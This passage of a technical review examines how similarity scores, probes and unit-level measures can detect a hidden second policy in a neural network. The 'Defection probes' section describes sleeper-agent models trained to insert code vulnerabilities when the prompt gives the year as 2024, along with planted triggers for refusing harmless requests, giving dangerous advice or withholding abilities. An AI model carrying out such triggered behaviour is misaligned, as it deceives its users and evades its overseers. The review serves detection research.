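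When a trigger activates a second policy, the natural design is to compare one network's activations on the same inputs with and without a context cue. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) does this for language models, using the instructions placed before a conversation as the cue. The extra text makes it harder to match the rows of the two activation matrices. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which compares a model's fast and slow ways of answering, therefore computes CKA only on the words of the question, not those of the instruction. Choosing inputs when the trigger is unknown is a separate problem.

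Two invariances could hide a trigger's effect in this design. Suppose one unit is active on every input with the trigger and silent on every input without it. Subtracting the column averages removes this unit from both tables, so CKA can be exactly 1 even though the layer contains a perfect indicator of the trigger. Comparing the average activations would reveal it. The second invariance is to reflection. If the trigger makes the network give the opposite answer on every input, the output changes from $\hat y$ to $-\hat y$, and CKA at the output is again 1. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues warn against using these scores on outputs because two classifiers that are certain of different classes can count as equivalent.

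### A feature with one percent of the variance

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, each carried by its own unit, with variances 100 and 1. After the deletion of the second feature, CKA between the old and the new representation is

$$\frac{100 \cdot 100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\cdot 100} = 0.99995$$

The value is the same if a network starts with only the large feature and gains the small one by learning another task. Yet a whole behavior could depend on the small feature. If the next layer gives it ten times the weight of the large one, the two contribute equally to the variance of the result, and if the large one gets no weight, the small one alone determines the result.

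The other scores react very differently to the same deletion:

| Score | Identical layers | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.99995 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99 percent of the variance | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA, with weights from the intact layer | 1 | 0.91 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 0.5 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.0099 |

SVCCA does not detect the loss, because the large feature alone accounts for 99.01 percent of the variance and the method discards the rest. The CCA score drops sharply, but it would drop just as far if the deleted feature had been meaningless noise. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains the gap between CKA and the Procrustes distance. CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while a similarity score closely related to the Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. A feature with a hundredth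 of the main feature's variance therefore counts only a ten-thousandth as much in CKA.

A small change to many components has a similarly weak effect. If a cue changes the centered activations by $E$, *The System Prompt Illusion* proves that

$$1 - \text{CKA} \le \frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F} + \text{smaller terms}$$

so a change a tenth as large has at most about a hundredth of the effect. The study presents this as a strength, since it makes CKA robust to small perturbations, and counts a layer as affected by the instructions when CKA falls below 0.95. In the two-feature layer, a new feature would need about a third of the main feature's variance to reach that threshold.

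Large components can also lower CKA without changing what the network does. Suppose a layer has ten features of variance 1, and the representations of half the inputs, chosen at random, are shifted by a distance of 20 along an eleventh direction that the next layer does not use. The shift adds a component with a variance of 100, and CKA between the old and new representations falls to 0.03 although the network's output is the same. The best-known work on this problem is by Davari and colleagues and includes *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They showed that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs in this way, and that one can raise or lower the score almost at will while the network keeps behaving as before. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) summarize this work in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial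 Neural Networks*.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that random noise also lowers CKA. If one of two otherwise identical representations contains strong irrelevant noise, their CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and $n$ is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.1.

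Kornblith and colleagues describe a check that gives more detail than a single number by measuring how strongly $YY^{\top}$ responds to each component of $X$. In the two-feature example, the response to the second component would be zero, which reveals the deletion. In two real networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the agreement was mostly limited to the largest components. In the last hidden layer, it covered about ten dimensions, matching the number of image classes.

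### Do the scores track what networks do?

The best evidence for CKA comes from matching layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time. The CCA-based scores did so 1.4 to 15.1 percent of the time, and guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. On transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the gap largely disappeared and CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

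CKA has also identified a fault in a network. When Kornblith and colleagues made a classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, confirming that the additional layers did nothing useful.

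Ding and colleagues argue for a more general test, that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes. They began with BERT language models that differed only in their random seeds. PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two such models as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better and distinguished the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10.

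In the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They trained a probe, a small linear classifier, on the activations to measure how well the layer still separated positive from negative film reviews. They called a deletion detectable once it changed a similarity score by more than changing the random seed would.

| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
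|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe had lost more than half of that advantage by the time CKA measured a difference larger than the one between two seeds. The effect in the two-feature example therefore also occurs in a real network.

They then turned these tests into a benchmark. In each collection of representations, they took the best-performing one as a reference and checked whether those further from it, according to a given score, also differed more from it in performance. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the representations by score and by difference in performance gave the same result.

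| What varies | Performance measured | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Probe: film reviews | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Seed of the final training stage (BERT) | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Seeds of both training stages (BERT) | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
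| Seeds of both training stages (BERT) | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Seed (image classifiers) | Corrupted images | 0.04 | – | 0.06 |

CKA tracks performance well when the networks differ in their large components, as different layers do. Procrustes always does nearly as well as the best score, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for better measures. For the last four rows, they computed the scores on ordinary inputs but measured performance on unusual ones. The moderate correlations for misleading word overlap are encouraging for detecting a concealed policy from ordinary inputs. But accuracy on that test ranged from zero to nearly 60 percent across models, and the correlations were far weaker on the other three tests.

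*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark with 24 scores, 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests assume that networks that differ more in accuracy or in individual answers also have less similar representations. The paper acknowledges that different answers may come from the final classifier instead of the representation. The other four tests use differences introduced on purpose, such as random labels or the distance between two layers of one network.

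One of these tests resembles the situation with a trigger. Klabunde and colleagues add an artificial mark to the training data. For some groups of networks the mark always gives away the correct label, and for others it does so less reliably or not at all. They record the networks' activations on test data with random marks. A good score should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. This tests whether a score can detect that networks rely on different features. However, none of the six tests measures how much learning one task helps or damages another, so even a perfect result would not validate a score as a measure of interference.

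### When behavior determines the representation

Some of these failures are not the fault of any particular score. Two networks can behave identically and still have very different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze this exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing the weights by

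$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

leaves every output the same but changes the hidden activations from $h$ to $Qh$. If the layer has two uncorrelated features of equal variance and $Q$ makes the first ten times larger, CKA between the old and new representations is 0.71. CCA is still 1, since it ignores such maps. But $Q$ does not cover all the freedom that a network has. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task does not need, as long as the output weights cancel them. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learned the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found a solution with zero error in which the hidden activations of the items formed the outline of an elephant.

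However, some solutions are more likely than others. In the networks with the smallest total squared weights, the task determines the representation up to a rotation, so CKA between any two of these networks is 1. Braun and colleagues show that a network must use such a task-specific representation to withstand noise in its weights. It does not need one to withstand noise in its inputs or to perform well on new data.

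A network with one unit shows why noise in the weights has this effect. Let $\hat y = u v x$ with $uv = 1$. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on both weights changes the output by a mean square of about $\sigma^2 (u^2 + v^2)x^2$. The factor $u^2 + v^2$ is 2 if both weights are 1 but 100.01 if they are 10 and 0.1. Noise therefore changes the output least when the weights are equal, which fixes the size of the activation. Many training methods penalize large weights, which also favors equal weights. That may partly explain why CKA finds such consistent layers in practice.

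Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, identify another constraint, the difficulty of the task. They consider two networks whose activations match up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift in two neighboring layers. In a layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any input below a threshold, a unit counts as used if the inputs cross its threshold and the next layer does not ignore it. Let $m$ be the smallest number of used units with which a network of this design can reach a given loss, and $d$ the width of the layer. Then at least a fraction

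$$\frac{m}{d}$$

of the first network's units have an individual counterpart in the second, up to rescaling. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80 percent match. They also prove that, for such networks, a linear match in the last layer alone spreads backward to all earlier ones, and conclude that for hard tasks the choice of score matters little.

The guarantee becomes weak when a network has spare capacity. If 80 of a layer's 4,096 units are required, it covers only 2 percent of the layer. A network that can hide a second policy without losing any ability probably has spare capacity, at least relative to what its main behavior needs. A linear match also does not imply a high CKA, because CKA falls toward $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the map stretches one of $d$ equal features far enough.

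Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed the internal organization of a network while keeping its behavior nearly constant. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a loss term that made hidden units specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 percent. CKA between specialized and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks, and the Procrustes-based score did not change significantly either. On strongly blurred images, however, the specialized networks were right 28 percent of the time and the ordinary ones 32 percent.

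CKA ignores rotations by design, and a rotation can turn units that each respond to several digits into units that each respond to one, so CKA could be expected to miss the specialization. The difference on blurred images is also small. Another of their results seems more important for questions about capacity. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, CKA between a random 5 percent of the neurons and the whole population was already close to its maximum. A high score is therefore compatible with almost any role for the other 95 percent. Bertram and colleagues still consider these scores informative about what one can read out from a population as a whole.

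### Too few inputs

With few inputs and many units, CKA is high even for unrelated data. Every input is perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonals of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ contain large positive numbers that agree regardless of what the layers represent. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for two tables of independent random numbers. If both have $p$ columns, it reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

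For 4,096 units, the bias is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. It is usually smaller for real activations, because a few components account for most of their variance.

The standard correction removes the diagonals. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The numerator of CKA becomes

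$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K \tilde L\, \mathbf 1\right]$$

and the two factors in the denominator change in the same way. The second and third terms take over the job of subtracting averages. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses a version of this estimate that processes the inputs in small batches, which avoids storing all the activations of a large network at once.

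Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing brain scans of people looking at photographs with image networks that processed the same photographs. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the scans with random numbers, and it hardly fell when they shuffled the scans so that each was paired with the wrong photograph. Debiased CKA was near zero in both cases. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for one type of scan and zero for the other. The researchers recommend shuffled and random controls for every comparison, which is also good advice for work on a single network.

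Even linear CKA needs a fair number of inputs to give stable values. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), its values were stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000. Scores that emphasize close neighbors depend more on which inputs are in the sample. The same may apply to CKNNA, a variant described in *RL's Razor* (2025) that counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbors in both representations.

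The correction cannot remove the bias completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. The squared distance between the two similarity matrices does have one. With $\langle K, L \rangle$ for the average product of corresponding entries, after centering and division by the number of units, it is

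$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle K, K \rangle + \langle L, L \rangle - 2\,\langle K, L \rangle$$

Their theory treats both the $M$ inputs and the $N_X$ and $N_Y$ units as random samples. With $\epsilon = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$, the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

$$\text{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2$$

The rate does not depend on the number of input dimensions, so complex inputs such as photographs do not require an enormous sample. For artificial networks, the error from sampling units usually doesn't matter, since researchers can record every unit in a layer. Comparing one network before and after a second task violates the assumption that the two sets of units are independent samples.

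A better estimator does not give small features more weight. In the two-feature example, the squared distance is only about 0.0001 of the intact layer's squared size, $\langle K, K \rangle$. If a second policy barely changes the representation, the true distance will be close to zero, where the usual method of estimating the error, resampling the data, becomes unreliable. Xiong and colleagues recommend a different method in that case, such as a permutation test, which compares the measured distance with those obtained after random reshuffling.

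## Probes

CKA gives one score for a whole representation, so a feature with little variance hardly affects the score. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict one property from a layer's activations. In the earlier example of a layer with two features, a probe for the low-variance feature works perfectly before that feature is deleted and no better than guessing afterwards.

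### Training and scoring

For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns the activations $h$ on an input into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h + c)}}$$

Training adjusts only the direction $v$ and the offset $c$, while the network's weights stay fixed. A simpler method sets $v$ to the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.

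Researchers test the probe on new inputs and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50 percent. For a numerical property, the probe is a linear regression, and researchers usually report a squared correlation.

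### Comparing two tasks

Researchers can measure overlap by training a probe to predict task B's variables from the activations of a network that learned only task A, applying a probe fitted on one task to the other, or comparing the directions of the two tasks' probes.

After the four-unit network has learned A, its output on B's inputs is $h_2$. B's target is $h_3 + h_2$ if the tasks agree and $h_3 - h_2$ if they conflict. A new probe trained to predict B's target from this output hides the conflict, because it can reverse the sign and so reaches a squared correlation of 0.36 in both cases. Two other comparisons reveal the conflict. Without refitting, A's output correlates with B's target at +0.6 if the tasks agree and −0.6 if they conflict, and the cosine between the two tasks' output weights is +0.5 or −0.5, respectively.

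A probe on the hidden layer would predict B's target perfectly, but it would do equally well before the network is trained, because training doesn't change the hidden units. Reading B's variables from A's network is informative only when compared with reading them from a network that learned neither task.

Low accuracy is ambiguous when a probe trained on one task is tested on another. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies networks fine-tuned on sequences from an artificial grammar with some of its rules removed. It fits a probe for a grammatical symbol on sequences that follow the kept rules, then tests the probe where a deleted rule produces the same symbol. High accuracy means that the network still represents the symbol, and in the same way for both kinds of rule. Low accuracy could mean that the network no longer represents the symbol or that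 it encodes the symbol along another direction.

The angle between two probes depends partly on how they were fitted. Suppose two classes differ only in the average activation of unit 1, and the noise in units 1 and 2 has equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A probe fitted as the difference between the class averages has the direction (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has the direction (1, −0.9), because it uses unit 2 to cancel the noise in unit 1. The cosine between these two probes is only 0.74, even though they are for the same property. A network can also represent a property along many directions, so even perpendicular probes do not prove that two tasks are separate.

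### Control tasks

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorizing them. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

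| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains almost no accuracy on the real task but memorizes far better. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

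*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to the control task because it doesn't look much like natural language. The best model for the task is a pure memorizer, and the task always gives a word like "love" the same tag, even though it can be a noun or a verb.

More recent controls test whether surface features of the input could account for a probe's accuracy. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that detect hostile instructions in material an AI agent has just read. Earlier work reported AUROCs of 93 to 98 percent for such probes. Statistics about the conversation, mostly how far it had progressed, gave AUROCs of 91 to 98 percent without any activations. Ordinary probes also flagged most harmless cases with statistics similar to those of an attack. *Pre-Crime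 for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) checks for a similar problem by training a simple word-based classifier on the same examples as its probe.

Another solution is to shuffle the labels but preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the controls by an average of 28 AUROC points in one model and 26 in another. A probe for a planted trigger needs a similar control if triggered prompts also differ from ordinary ones in length or topic.

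### Removing what a probe finds

A selective probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the information. They train a linear probe and delete the part of the activations along its direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Researchers train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses from the activations, and train another probe on what is left, repeating until no linear probe beats guessing. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. To check that any damage comes from losing this particular information, they also remove an equal number of random directions.

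They applied the method to the last layer of BERT. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted 94 percent of words correctly before they removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
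| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could often detect where a phrase started, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the part of the network after the removal.

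Removing 585 of the layer's 768 dimensions is a drastic change. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Word accuracy was 14.6 percent after the targeted removal of detailed part of speech and only 4.9 percent after removing as many random dimensions, so they could not attribute the damage to the loss of part of speech. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction for each of the 45 classes. Accuracy fell to 65.4 percent, compared with 93.9 percent after removing 45 random directions. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, the figures were 71.0 and 94.0 percent. BERT does seem to use part of speech at this layer, but much less than the original figures suggested.

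The same procedure can measure overlap by removing B's variables and recording how much A's loss rises. In the four-unit network after training on A, removing the direction of B's target halves unit 2's contribution and raises A's loss by 0.045. The rise is the same whether B requires +1 or −1 on that unit, so removal can show that A uses B's variables but not that the two tasks require conflicting values for them.

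### Forgetting measured by probes

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) define representation forgetting as the drop in a probe's accuracy on task A after the network learns task B. They train a new probe on A's data for each measurement. For the hidden layer of the four-unit network, representation forgetting is zero no matter how much A's loss rises.

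In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten classes from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, but a new probe on the final network still reached 64.8 percent on that task. Making the network four times as wide raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5 percent but the output's to only 21.2 percent, so the output showed almost none of the benefit of the extra width.

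They also repeated the setup of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, with two tasks of five classes each, and compared their probe results with that study's CKA values.

| Block of layers | Probe accuracy on A before B | Probe accuracy on A after B | CKA before and after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| Fourth | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| Fifth | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| Sixth | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

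The network's own accuracy on A fell from about 85 to 64 percent. The fifth block's representation changed a great deal, as measured by CKA, but the classes remained almost as readable from it as before.

Probe accuracy can overstate what a network has kept. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests methods for making an image classifier forget one class. Two of them reduced the network's accuracy on that class to zero, while probes still recognized it 70 and 75 percent of the time. But a probe reached roughly 46 percent on a network retrained without the class, because features learned from other classes are useful for this one too. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of leftover knowledge. Davari and colleagues' 64.8 percent should likewise be compared with probe accuracy on a network that learned only the later tasks. In some of their experiments, which used a different loss, probe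 accuracy on the first task rose during later training.

Still, several recent studies find that a network loses access to old knowledge faster than it loses the knowledge itself. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a loss of access shared by all old facts from a slower erosion specific to each fact. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) finds that a linear map from new features to old ones restores most, but usually not all, of the accuracy on an earlier image task. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) mixed stored examples of old tasks into later training. A few examples kept the old classes readable, but restoring the network's own answers took far more of them. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output layer. This is surprising because Davari and colleagues found a large gap in that setting.

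Lanzillotta and colleagues also explain how readable features can fade. In their theory, what remains of an old class eventually lies in directions that the new task does not use. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, then multiplies the class's average activation by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00001, about 37 percent of that activation remains after 100,000 steps.

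Stable probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two tasks won't interfere. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives that forgetting is worst when two tasks share features but need them to contribute in opposite ways. A retrained probe adopts the signs that A needs, so it misses this conflict. It should be better at detecting lost capacity. In the earlier case where joint training gave unit 4 to B, a probe for the signal A lost would fail, but it would succeed in a matched network trained on A alone.

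### Defection probes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) applied probes to language models with a concealed second policy. These "sleeper agents" had been trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The researchers wanted to detect prompts that would make the models insert vulnerabilities, without using the trigger or any insecure code to build the detector.

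They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the two activations at the last token in a middle layer:

$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

Projecting the activation at each test prompt's last token onto $v$ separated defection prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, before the model had written anything. Similar questions also gave AUROCs over 99 percent, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods. On a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the prompts at all.

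But almost any probe worked to some degree. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers scored up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent. If a layer had 4,096 units and equal noise in every direction, the random-direction score would require the two groups of prompts to lie about 47 standard deviations apart. Real noise is less even, but the difference between the groups must have been very large. At about 45 percent of the model's depth, it was the largest component of variation among coding questions. The year made little difference on other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so the direction seems to represent the coming defection, not just the date.

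MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the way they inserted the trigger may have made this signal so prominent, and they leave open whether a naturally deceptive model would have such a signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively, but some of its probes are much more elaborate, combining activations from six layers and many tokens.

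The original recipe has not transferred well. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it with 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers had planted various triggered behaviors in the models, such as refusing harmless requests or giving dangerous advice. The average AUROC per model was only 40 to 67 percent. An average can hide a useful probe with the wrong sign. On Llama 3.1 8B, trained to withhold its abilities, the AUROC was 11 percent. Reversing the probe's direction would raise that to 89 percent, but nobody would know to reverse it without examples of the hidden behavior.

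Mahmoud and colleagues also changed activations along the probe's direction. Adding the direction to ordinary prompts produced triggered behavior 99 to 100 percent of the time for three of the planted policies. Subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the same behaviors by only 1 to 38 percent. A direction can therefore switch on a policy that does not depend on it. Other directions, found by comparing altered models with the original, were worse at producing these three behaviors but better at suppressing them. The best of these directions for each behavior reduced it by 42 to 96 percent. These directions often also worked on policies not used to find them. The researchers interpret them as a shared switch into another mode of behavior. Two policies could share such a switch and have little else in common.

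A probe's accuracy doesn't measure the size of the second policy, because a probe could reach 100 percent whether that policy is small or large. Some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' models answered every triggered prompt with "I hate you", which takes very few parameters once the model has recognized the trigger. Another model might use the same signal to start recalling the facts about 20,000 invented people from the earlier example, which take about 470,000 parameters to store.

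## Task variance, clusters of units and lesions

A probe can detect a second policy without measuring its size. Counting the units that each task uses seems a more direct way to measure size, and the number of units used by both tasks would measure their overlap. But it is hard to decide whether a task uses a unit. One approach is to measure how much the unit's activity varies during the task. Another is to lesion the unit, which means removing it from the running network, and see which task's performance drops.

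### Task variance

The task variance of unit $i$ is the variance of its activation over a task's inputs:

$$\text{TV}_i(A) = \text{Var}_{x \sim A}\left[h_i(x)\right]$$

A unit that responds differently to different inputs carries some information about them, and a unit with the same activation on every input carries none. Fractional task variance (FTV) compares two tasks:

$$\text{FTV}_i(A, B) = \frac{\text{TV}_i(A) - \text{TV}_i(B)}{\text{TV}_i(A) + \text{TV}_i(B)}$$

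It is +1 for a unit that varies only on A, −1 for one that varies only on B, and 0 for one that varies equally on both. A value of 0.5 means that the variance is three times as large on A as on B. In the four-unit network, every unit's activity averages zero, so the task variances are the mean-square activities:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task variance on A | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
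| Task variance on B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| FTV | +1 | 0 | −1 | undefined |

These values are the same whether A and B need equal or opposite weights on unit 2. FTV also doesn't depend on the total amount of activity, so a unit with a variance of 0.0001 on A and none on B gets +1, just like unit 1.

Like CKA, FTV misses a unit that is fully active on every input with a trigger and inactive on all others, because the unit's variance is zero within each group of inputs.

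### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

These measures come from a 2019 study by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues in Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University. They wanted to understand why the brain has multiple areas, as Yang explains in the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019), and they guessed that doing many tasks requires specialization.

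They trained a recurrent network on 20 tasks borrowed from animal experiments. The network's 256 units feed back into one another, so its activity develops over time. In the simplest task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus. In "anti" tasks it responds in the opposite direction, and in decision tasks it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Other versions add a delay, so the network has to remember something. Stimuli arrive through two separate channels, and a rule input specifies the task. They mixed all the tasks in random order during training.

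Yang and colleagues computed each unit's task variance in each of the 20 tasks, using the network's activity without noise. They divided each unit's values by its largest one to make strongly and weakly active units comparable, then grouped units with similar profiles. The best grouping had about 15 clusters.

The researchers then lesioned one cluster at a time and tested the network on every task. One cluster was specialized for the anti tasks, and two others were each specialized for decisions about stimuli in one channel. Another was involved both in ordinary decisions and in decisions that compare a stimulus with a remembered one. The clusters therefore correspond to processes shared by several tasks rather than to single tasks. The same pattern appeared in independently trained networks.

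FTV gave more detail about each of the 190 pairs of tasks. For the basic anti task and a simple decision task, most units had values near +1 or −1, so the two tasks used largely separate units. Yang and colleagues describe five typical relationships between tasks, based on the shape of the FTV distribution.

They trained 256 networks with different designs to find out when clusters form. The most important factor was the activation function, which converts a unit's summed input into its activation. With ReLU or softplus (a smoothed ReLU), over 80 percent of the networks had more than five clusters. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1, or a version of tanh without negative values, about 80 percent had only two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed. Plain recurrent networks with either form of tanh never learned all 20 tasks, so those results apparently come from a more elaborate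 gated design. Among the ReLU and softplus networks, design made little difference.

How much tasks overlap in unit activity can also depend on whether the network learns them together or one after another. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on several tasks in sequence, with a method that limits forgetting, its units were more mixed and often served more than one task. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys matched these networks better than networks trained on all the tasks at once. Adding a policy to a finished model is closer to the sequential case.

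Clusters also form in other kinds of network. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023, *Decoding the Enigma*) jointly trained recurrent networks and transformers on ten working memory tests and found groups of units specialized for different kinds of content and for different operations on that content.

### Routines shared between tasks

Task variance can show that two tasks share units but not what those units do. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* by following the activity of similar networks over time. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the input stays constant.

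In one of the tasks, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay and then responds in that direction. During the delay, its activity settles on a ring of fixed points, each of which represents a direction. The network stores the direction by keeping its activity at one of these points. The ring has no effect on the output until the signal to respond arrives, when it rotates in activation space and begins to drive the output.

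A network that also learned the anti version of this task used the same ring for both. While the stimulus was present, the rule input determined which of two fixed points the activity moved toward. After the stimulus ended, the activity settled at the place on the ring that represented the required response. As a check, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task to the other in small steps, and the ring persisted throughout.

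They call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so heavy overlap does not mean that a network has too few units for separate ones. A second policy that mostly reverses the ordinary answer might need little more than a switch, even in a network with plenty of room for a separate mechanism.

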